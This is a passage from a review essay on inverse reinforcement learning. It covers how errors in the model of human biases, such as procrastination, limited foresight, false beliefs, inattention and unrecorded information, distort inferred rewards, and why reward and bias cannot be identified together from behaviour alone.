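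The guarantees in the two papers also differ in kind. The bound applies to one person with one true reward, and averages over the records that this person might produce. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible person, so a single unusual reward is enough to violate it. They suggest a weaker requirement, that the inferred reward be close to the true one with high probability, but they don't calculate that probability for realistic people.

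A small error in the human model is therefore most likely to cause only a small error in the reward when the task has a few well-chosen features, the weights are moderate in size, and people's behavior clearly shows their preferences. For such tasks, the experiments, the bound and the continuity argument all support this conclusion.

But these conditions are themselves assumptions about the person, and current practice is moving away from them. The largest reward model for Google Maps had about 360 million parameters, and language-model developers use neural networks as rewards. With so many parameters, many rewards fit the data almost equally well, so something other than the data has to determine which one is learned. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that someone who relies on their theorem's bound when its condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

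Statisticians have had a related dispute in which both results are also correct. Hong and colleagues cite work from 2015 showing that Bayesian inference can reach opposite conclusions from two very similar models, and work from 2020 showing that the inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers narrow the disagreement but don't resolve it. Villin and colleagues calculate how much true reward a machine loses by planning with the inferred reward, rather than the distance or angle between the two rewards. For small errors, this loss is about half the squared error weighted by the curvature in the environment where the machine will act. An error of 1,000 points in a direction with no curvature causes no loss in that environment, but the same error can cause a large loss in another environment where that direction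 affects behaviour.

The weighting explains part of the disagreement. A large numerical error may be harmless, as Skalse and Abate argue, and a small error in the directions that matter does little harm, as Hong and colleagues found. The outcome in a new environment depends on whether the demonstrations covered the directions that matter there. Villin and colleagues allow extra error for people who depart from the model, and their result supports the optimistic view because a small departure adds only a small loss. But the result assumes a known list of features, weights of limited size and a reward that depends only on the state and action. These assumptions exclude many of the pairs behind the pessimistic theorems.

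Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, provide evidence for the other side. They study records from several people of different ability and assume the observer knows an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. One method keeps every reward consistent with all those limits. If the limits are true and at least one person is nearly perfect, the best policy looks nearly optimal under every remaining reward, however badly the others perform.

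A maximum-entropy method can fail on the same data. Kim and colleagues give it a separate rationality parameter for each person, set from the known limits, and prove that its error can stay above a fixed amount even as the consistent rewards converge on the correct one. This happens because maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. If several poor drivers share a bad habit, their driving counts as evidence that the habit is rewarding, and one excellent driver may not outweigh them.

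Like the negative theorem from 2022, this proof uses data constructed to make the method fail, so it doesn't show how often the failure would occur. It is still harder to dismiss than an example that relies on a habit confined to a trillionth of the range, because records that mix skilled and unskilled people are common. Kim and colleagues give robot operators and the people who rate language models' answers as examples.

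Other researchers have mostly cited the pessimistic side of the dispute. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from behaviour as potentially "highly brittle" to errors in the human model, citing Hong and colleagues and the first paper by Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues' adversarial theorem supports that description, but their Lunar Lander results do not, because the estimate of where ten real players were trying to land improved steadily as the model of those players improved.

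## What do particular human biases do to the inferred reward, and can a better model correct them?

The theorems and experiments so far mostly treat an error in the human model as simply large or small. Psychologists describe specific errors, such as procrastination or overlooking an option, and researchers have added several of these to the human model one at a time. In simulations, this usually corrects much of the resulting error in the inferred reward if the researcher has identified the right bias. There is less evidence from real people. Three of the studies below used human data, from 12 players of a video game, 99 participants in road simulators, and intensive care treatment records, but none compared the inferred reward with a known true one.

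### Procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can either work and lose 1 point or wait and lose none. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After day 9 she can't earn the reward. She waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth. The observer sees only these choices and has to infer R.

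Someone who plans consistently would do the task on day 1 or never, so every day of waiting looks like evidence that R is too small to justify the work. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference for an observer who assumes consistent planning plus an unknown amount of random error. After six days, this observer is very confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it on day 9, the estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it began, because the observer now explains all her behaviour as very erratic choice. The observer has learned almost nothing about R in nine days, and an assistant that acted on day 6 would have wrongly assumed that Alice didn't care about the paper.

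Steinhardt and Evans then allow for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides a future reward by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience. This can produce procrastination. Suppose Alice's k is 1 per day, the work of writing a paper has a reward of −1, and the finished paper has a reward of 2.5 one day later. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or 0.33, so Alice waits, intending to start the next day. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the last day the alternative is to get nothing, so she works. This can't happen with an ordinary discount factor, because if the task is worth doing, delay only shrinks the gain.

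An observer who considers both kinds of person, and jointly infers R, the noise and the impatience, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. A longer deadline would widen the gap between the two observers. The better model prevents a false conclusion here, but the observer still doesn't learn how much the paper matters to her.

### Limited foresight

Alice can see all nine days but weighs them badly, whereas other people don't look that far ahead. Standard methods assume that a person adds up rewards over all future steps, but laboratory work suggests that people plan only a few steps ahead, and less deeply under time pressure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds both findings into Adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell a person's actions from a policy's.

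The program learns one reward and several planners that share it. Each planner adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. Another part of the program sets the weight of each planner according to the current situation. The data come from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of moves, in episodes kept back for testing, on which each program's most likely action matched the participant's.

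| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth can differ between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth can differ between situations | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Among methods that learn a reward, assuming that people have limited foresight clearly improves prediction. For pedestrians, more than half of the gain comes from limiting the planning depth at all, and for drivers most of it comes from letting the depth vary. Plain imitation predicts best on both tasks, although a simple rule based on the time left before a collision does as well on the highway.

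Switching the human model changed the inferred reward little more than retraining with the same method did. For pedestrians, rewards from the standard and new methods correlate at about 0.75, compared with about 0.80 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same method. For drivers, the figures are about 0.86 and 0.83 to 0.88. Kim and colleagues compare two inferred rewards with each other, which can't show which is closer to what the participants wanted.

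Separating reward from planning does seem useful in one respect. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrians' situations into ten groups by position on the road and distance from cars. Under both rewards, stepping forward scores higher than waiting in all ten groups, but participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six. The new program's policy also favors waiting in four of those six. It accounts for those pauses as planning around traffic by people who want to cross, rather than as enjoyment of standing still.

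The evidence that the program measures a person's foresight is weaker. Among pedestrians, those whose estimated depth varied less reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people scored. On the highway task, the estimated change in depth near another car was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

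### False beliefs about what actions do

The driver who thinks the 15-minute route takes 9 minutes plans sensibly from a false belief. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) propose learning such beliefs first. They watch a person perform tasks whose rewards are already known and look for the beliefs about cause and effect that make the person's actions most probable. They then use those beliefs in place of the real dynamics in the soft Bellman equations and infer the reward for a new task in the usual way.

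In the commute example, if the observer knew from another source that the driver loses 0.397 points per minute, they could infer the driver's belief about travel time from the route shares. The driver takes the slow route on 51% of mornings and the 10-minute route on 34%, so the log-odds are about 0.397, which equals the loss from one extra minute. The driver must therefore think that the slow route takes 9 minutes.

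One known task may not be enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person is trying to reach a flag, any action they take is consistent with believing that it leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by using several tasks with different goals and requiring a single set of beliefs to explain the person's actions in all of them. They also try restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce, which helps when the person's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

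In tests on simulated people moving around a grid, maximum causal entropy inference failed to learn their rewards when it assumed that they knew what their moves would do. It recovered accurate rewards when it instead used estimates of their beliefs learned from other tasks. Learning the beliefs and the rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Hong and colleagues' later bounds cover slight misbeliefs, but the simulated people's misbeliefs were severe enough to make the ordinary method useless.

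In the human experiment, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The beliefs that best explained their play described a slower game than the real one. Reddy and colleagues then used those beliefs in a program that assisted the players. It worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

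This is good evidence that the learned beliefs resemble the players' real ones, because help based on badly wrong estimates should have made the craft harder to fly. The experiment doesn't test reward inference, since the program never had to work out what the players wanted. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, and in the continuous tasks Reddy and colleagues described them with at most seven numbers.

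### Limited attention

A driver who understands ice can still fail to notice it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who keeps only some of the objects on the road in mind. Keeping an object in mind takes one point of mental effort, so it makes sense to ignore a parked car on the far side of the road. The driver may also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of object. After choosing which objects to attend to, the driver plans as if the others didn't exist.

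The model was tested on a small grid where reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car on it slips sideways with probability 0.4. A simulated driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drove through one scenario 100 times.

Banerjee and colleagues then gave ordinary inverse reinforcement learning several advantages. They supplied the true rewards, so the program only had to explain the remaining behaviour. It could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and it could adjust the driver's noise and discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The simulated driver used two icy patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted policy used the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted policy was also noisier and sometimes missed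 the goal.

Banerjee and colleagues picked this scenario to show that such a failure is possible, and they tried only a few kinds of bonus. With a separate reward for every state and action, a program can match any set of action probabilities, as in the log-probability example. But the driver decides what to notice once, at the start, so someone who overlooks ice early in a trip will overlook it later too. Even with that reward, a policy that depends only on the car's current position can't reproduce this link between early and later oversights.

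The attention model can recover the habits themselves. In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers, each observed for 125 trips, the program estimated the tendencies to notice ice and cones well. It had more trouble with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to relevant parked cars whatever their habit. The habit therefore has little effect on what they do. In a smaller but more realistic test, with 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, the program recovered three other attention habits from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. It was given the true reward in all of these tests. Banerjee and colleagues leave two tasks to later work, inferring the reward and the attention habits together and testing the method on human behaviour.

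### Options the person never considered

Inattentive people can also miss an option entirely. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

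To find out when such errors matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing the best path they knew of across grids with patches of lava. The robot inferred a reward from each choice using the wrong list of paths the person could have taken. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost by planning with this inferred reward instead of one inferred using the correct list. Negative regret means the wrong list happened to help. In the table, the "best path" is the best across both lists, and each row averages 24 trials.

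| Did the person know the best path? | The robot's list of paths | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some the person knew | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes some the person didn't know | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes some the person didn't know | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The errors in the first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the person's list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. The average regret is then zero if both arrangements are equally likely. The error is therefore harmless on average over many people, but it can still help or hurt in a particular case. A robot also tends to be too sure of its answer when its list is too short, and not sure enough when its list is too long.

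The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst path on the robot's list. Suppose a driver knows only the 12- and 15-minute routes and sensibly takes the 12-minute one. An observer who lists only the 10- and 12-minute routes sees the driver take the slower of the two and infers that the driver likes long journeys. In the same way, a simulated person who chose the less bad of two poor paths led the robot to infer that the person liked lava.

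Adding the 15-minute route to the observer's list reduces the error. A driver who always takes the 12-minute route then seems to slightly dislike travelling, by about 0.08 points per minute. This fits Freedman and colleagues' advice to make the list too long rather than too short. But if the driver takes the 15-minute route by mistake even now and then, the sign reverses and the driver seems to like travelling.

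The average regret of 2.06 is higher than the typical regret. The median was zero in every row, so the wrong list usually left the robot's plan no worse. The worst trial had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of the last row's average. Most of these lists were also random. A separate test used a more natural bias, in which the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have been better. The regret in that test was 0.67.

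### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the person knows more than the observer. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's data omit blood pressure, the doctors seem to choose B three times as often as A for identical patients. A maximum-entropy observer infers that B is better by log 3, or about 1.1 points, and that the doctors make a mistake with a quarter of patients. A machine that maximised this reward would give B to everyone and so treat a quarter of them wrongly.

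Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to have acted almost optimally, without trying to recover the information itself. They first fit an ordinary maximum causal entropy reward and freeze it. They then add a separate correction to the reward for each patient, keeping the corrections as small as possible while making the recorded actions probable. The average size of the corrections is their measure of how much information may be missing.

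The measure was tested by deliberately hiding information. In simulated navigation, one hidden yes-or-no fact required corrections of size 1.2. Two decisions that depended on the same hidden fact required 1.1, and two that depended on separate hidden facts required 2.7. The table gives the results for a simulated cancer treatment and for real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care, where clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Correction sizes can be compared only within a task.

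| Task | What the program could see | Actions matched by ordinary reward | Actions matched after correction | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (simulated) | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer (simulated) | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer (simulated) | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care (real) | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
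| Intensive care (real) | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care (real) | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The correction is larger when more useful information is missing. Adding features that predict little barely changes it, as it should. The jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program fits each patient's correction to the same actions used to measure accuracy. With large enough corrections, it could match any record.

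The intensive care result also depends on assuming that the clinicians were nearly optimal. Even with every recorded feature, the ordinary reward fails to match more than a third of their decisions. Benac and colleagues make this assumption, so they attribute the mismatch to unrecorded information, such as bedside assessments. Someone who assumed instead that the record was complete could attribute it to clinicians' errors, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

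### People who are still learning

A person who is new to a task makes many mistakes that later disappear, but their choices may never reveal the whole reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a person who always picks the same option. This behaviour is optimal both if that option is the only good one and if all options are equally good, so an observer can't tell which is true.

They get a better result for someone who keeps making noisy choices while their own estimates of the rewards become accurate. The observer just counts how often the person has taken each option so far and uses the logarithms of those shares as rewards, after dividing by the rationality parameter β and fixing the total. For a single repeated choice, the error after t choices is, with high probability, at most about

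(1/κ) × [(2/β) √(2L/t) + f(t)/t].

Here f(t) is the sum of the person's errors about the rewards so far, and κ is the probability of the rarest option. L grows only logarithmically with the number of options and the length of the record. The first term inside the brackets is ordinary sampling error. The second is the average size of the person's errors, so the observer's estimate improves as the person learns.

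Suppose a driver tries the three routes at random for 20 mornings and then follows the maximum-entropy rule with a penalty of 0.397 per minute. The inferred penalty is about 0.29 after 100 mornings and about 0.39 after 1,000. The estimate improves because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran no experiments. Their result requires the observer to know β and the person to keep choosing inferior options often enough to count.

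Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try instead to recover what the learner currently believes about the options, which may be false. Their example is a friend trying out slot machines. A common strategy is to play each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. If the friend does this, an observer can infer how much worse than the favourite the friend thinks each machine is. The observer needs the friend's current choice probabilities and their uncertainty about each machine, which depends on how often they have played it.

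This works only while the friend is still exploring. Once they play one machine almost every time, many different beliefs about the others would produce the same behaviour, and a tiny error in the estimated probabilities causes a large error in the inferred beliefs. Recovering the true payouts is even harder. Petriconi and colleagues cite a 2022 result that, for efficient learners, the smallest achievable error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. To halve that error, an observer who has watched 100 rounds would have to watch 100 million. Their own evidence is proofs and simulations.

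### When a known bias helps

A better human model can do more than correct the errors that biases cause. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared eight kinds of bias in simulated people, including short-sightedness, optimism, random error and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or directly check that person's true reward. The observer was given the exact bias and its strength, and had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates in each of 20 small random environments.

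For seven of the eight biases, the observer identified the reward better at one or more strengths of the bias than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. With records of 30 steps, optimism helped most. An optimist takes a risk for a large prize but not for a small one, while a careful person would avoid the risk in both cases, so the optimist's behaviour reveals more about the size of the prize. Random mistakes helped in the same way to distinguish the two drivers who both preferred the avenue.

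In a driving simulation, a driver wants to merge between two cars, and an observer has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer's average log loss is 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 (log 4) from guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead and cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road. With three-step planning, the average loss falls to 0.69, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of one half instead of one quarter.

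Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat each biased person as merely noisy. The resulting inferences were often worse than the observer's initial guess before seeing any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one further off. An observer who assumes they saw both infers that the larger reward is hardly better. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed noise. Even an observer who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than one who ignored short-sightedness.

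Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with each bias at its most helpful strength, and extreme strengths often made inference worse. Their results therefore show that a known bias *can* help, but not that the biases people actually have do help. On the short commute, a known bias makes inference harder. If the observer knows that the driver believes the slow route takes 9 minutes, the inferred cost is correct, but the observer needs about twice as many mornings for the same precision because the journey times the driver has in mind differ less than the real ones. All these cases also require someone to know the bias, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) reports mixed results from learning it from data.

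### Which biases do the most harm

These studies measure harm in different ways, so their numbers can't be used to rank the biases. The short commute allows a rough comparison. Each driver below chooses by the maximum-entropy rule with a true cost of 0.397 per minute, apart from the bias described. The observer knows the normal journey times of 10, 12 and 15 minutes and assumes no bias. The strengths of the biases are invented.

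| Driver | Average minutes by the observer's map | Inferred cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Tries routes at random for the first 20 of 1,000 mornings | 11.03 | 0.39 |
| Hears on the radio that the 10-minute road will take 20 minutes, on 30% of mornings | 11.48 | 0.22 |
| Overlooks the 10-minute road on half of mornings | 11.85 | 0.12 |
| Considers only the next stretch of road at each junction | 12.47 | −0.03 |
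| Has never heard of the 10-minute road | 12.70 | −0.09 |
| Believes that the 15-minute road takes 9 minutes | 12.84 | −0.12 |

The radio listener makes better decisions than the observer realises, yet seems to care little more than half as much about time as they do. The last three drivers appear to like travelling, because their biases operate every morning and keep them off the fastest road most of the time. This raises their average travel time above the 12.33 minutes of a driver who doesn't care about time. The first three drivers are biased only on some mornings, so the inferred value they place on time still has the right sign.

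The published results fit this pattern reasonably well. The largest losses came when people didn't know the best option and the observer didn't know their alternatives. Systematic false beliefs made the standard method fail on simulated people. Learners do the least lasting harm to the inferred reward, provided they go on to choose in the way the observer assumes. The evidence on short-sightedness is mixed. It badly misled the observer in Chan and colleagues' simulations, but allowing for it barely changed the rewards inferred from 99 real people. Those people may have looked far enough ahead for their tasks, or the rewards inferred with and without the allowance may be wrong in the same way.

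## What can be done when the bias is unknown?

Every correction so far requires someone to specify the person's bias in advance. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we can't instead infer the bias and the reward together from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe.

### One record, two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases, and a human model is an observer's guess at the planner. They assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

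Every reward function passes this test with some planner, because we can choose the planner p that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

A less artificial example uses negation. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Then −p with reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with reward R. For example, a perfect planner who wants to arrive early and a perfectly perverse planner who wants to arrive late both take the 10-minute route. In the maximum-entropy model, too, a driver with a rationality parameter of 1 who loses 0.397 points per minute behaves exactly like one with a parameter of −1 who gains 0.397 points per minute. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the parameter is positive, which no record of journeys could justify.

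Watching people in varied environments can identify the reward when the human model is right, but it doesn't help when the bias is unknown. A perverse driver who wants the opposite of what an ordinary driver wants, and always chooses the worst action for his own goal, will drive the same way as the ordinary driver in every new town.

When nothing is known about the reward, a cautious policy gives a machine little protection. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which shows that for any policy there is some reward under which the loss is at least half the largest possible. For example, if two routes are each worth 1 or −1, the safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses an average of 1 point out of a possible 2 when the routes differ in value.

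### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They describe three explanations that fit any policy π.

| Planner | Reward | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
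| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | The person wants to do anything else and always fails |

A program that contains a planner and a reward needs only a few more symbols to apply the planner to the reward and output π. No explanation that fits can therefore be much simpler than π. The three explanations in the table each add only a few symbols to π, so they are close to the minimum. Penalising long running times doesn't rule them out, and neither does limiting the complexity of the reward alone or of the planner alone, since each explanation has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner.

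Simplicity doesn't separate R from −R either, because two minus signs add very little to a program. Nor does this small difference in length reliably favour the true reward, since it depends on how someone writes the program. For example, a program that stores each route's minutes and picks the smallest number is slightly shorter than one that stores minus the minutes and picks the largest. If we treat the stored numbers as the reward and the selection rule as the planner, the shorter program describes a driver who wants long journeys but always picks the quickest route.

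Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

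### Replies to the theorem

One objection to the conjecture is that the degenerate explanations are built from π, and the shortest program for π might itself work by applying the true planner to the true reward. A search for simple explanations would then find the true one first, however complicated it was in absolute terms. This objection is fair, and evidence that the true explanation is complicated doesn't refute it. But it doesn't rule out the negated explanation, which is about as simple as the true one and has the opposite goal.

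Another reply is that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it works well. Physicists could also describe the history of the universe as an empty initial state plus a "law" that lists everything that happens, but they successfully use simpler laws. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever data arrive, and that this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used for prediction. It does matter for an assistant, which takes the 10-minute road if it maximises R and the 15-minute road if it maximises −R.

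Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They treat this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They are not pessimistic, because people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that commuters aren't perverse. It is harder to find an assumption that would let us determine whether a driver takes the slow route because they misjudge it or because they like the view.

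Looking inside the person's decision process might help. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. These goals are opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. Only one of the decision processes uses her cards, though. To use this with real people, we would have to know what the processes in a brain represent, which is itself a hard problem.

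### Learning the bias from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept that some assumptions are necessary and ask whether weak ones are enough. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. A perverse planner also does this, so they further assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

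A neural network serves as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate the repeated Bellman updates of ordinary planning, but the details are learned in training. The program can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

When some rewards are known, the program learns the planner from 7,000 tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. When none are known, it first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal people. It then infers rewards for all 8,000 tasks and adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

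Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. One person was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where moves would lead, and one was underconfident. They simulated each person with and without random noise. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a machine earns by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over the six people in each group.

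| Planner assumed or learned | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal people | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational people | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

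Learning the planner gives the best average scores, but much of the gain comes from not having to know whether the person is noisy. For people without noise, learning the bias does no better than assuming there is none. Shah and colleagues suggest that such people usually reach the best square despite their biases, and that knowing this square is enough to score well. The gains are clearest for noisy people who discount hyperbolically, where learning the planner with known rewards raises the score from about 76%, under the Boltzmann assumption, to almost 99%.

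Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network as the planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. For the optimal person, exact planning recovers 98% of the reward and the learned planners recover 86% to 89%. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because exact planning recovers only 9% for the same person with noise added. An exact planner that also allowed for noise would be a fairer comparison.

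The version with no starting assumption shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, because choosing the program that predicted actions best would have meant choosing the worst reward. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, this version predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, more than any other version, but its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Exact planning predicted only 26% of the actions, partly because many squares have several equally good moves, but its rewards earned 98%.

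These simulations used thousands of tasks per person and made the strong assumption that a person has the same bias across all tasks. Shah and colleagues themselves expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume that people's policies don't change over time. *Supervised Reward Inference* also relies on known rewards, but it trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate planner. It still needs people whose rewards someone can label, and who err in the same way as the people it will later be used on.

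Knowing the reward also doesn't reveal all of a person's or machine's beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its usual patients. Now every patient takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one set of beliefs that fits everything observed so far, the treatments succeed in 20% and 80% of cases after the change, while under another they succeed in 80% and 40%. So even an observer who knows the system's goal can't say which treatment it will choose.

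### Keeping every reward that could be right

An observer can work from a bound on how much the bias worsens the person's results, without identifying the bias. Kim and colleagues keep every reward that is consistent with known bounds on how far each person falls short of optimal. These bounds don't depend on why the person falls short.

Suppose a minute on the short commute, which has routes of 10, 12 and 15 minutes, is worth either −1 or +1 point. The table shows how far three of the earlier drivers fall short in each case.

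| Driver | Average minutes | Shortfall if the driver dislikes travelling | Shortfall if the driver likes travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the maximum-entropy rule | 11.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Picks at random on 20% of mornings | 11.27 | 1.27 | 3.73 |
| Believes the slow route takes 9 minutes | 12.84 | 2.84 | 2.16 |

With a limit of 2 points, the observer correctly infers that the first two drivers dislike travelling. The driver with the false belief loses 2.84 points, so a correct limit for that driver must be at least 2.84, and any such limit leaves open whether the driver likes or dislikes travelling. This is better than the maximum-entropy estimate, which gives the wrong sign with high confidence. But if the observer is too optimistic and sets the limit at 2.5, the observer rules out the right answer and keeps only the wrong one.

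Records from more people can narrow the set of possible rewards. If another commuter with the same wishes averages 10.5 minutes and has a limit of 1 point, a liking for travel is ruled out. Kim and colleagues prove that an additional record never enlarges the set as long as the limits are true. They also prove that the set can converge on the right rewards even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one person's record. This requires the limits to be nearly exact as well as true.

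In Kim and colleagues' main test, simulated people crossed a grid with 20 portals, each person knowing about only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. Their method reduced this shortfall from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method reduced it only from 0.564 to 0.550, because people who ignore most portals make ignoring portals look rewarding.

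Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score ranked a correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70% of the time, against 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for guessing. Neither test used real people. When nobody knows the demonstrators' limits, they suggest assuming loose ones at first and tightening them while checking performance, which brings back some of the guesswork.

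The set always contains constant rewards, so a machine still needs a rule for choosing among the rest. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline, such as random behaviour, by the largest margin. This goes wrong again for the driver with the false belief, whose journeys are longer on average than random choice would make them. The driver outperforms the baseline only under a reward that favours long journeys.

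*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that taking the average of all the rewards in the set is no more neutral, because some policies are optimal under more of the possible rewards than others. On the short commute, two of the three routes share a stretch to a junction. Before we have watched anyone drive, if we draw a reward for each of the four roads uniformly between −1 and 1, going through the junction is best about 64% of the time.

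### Training against an opponent

Some errors concern only the dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that learns from an expert acting in a different environment, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving another make of car.

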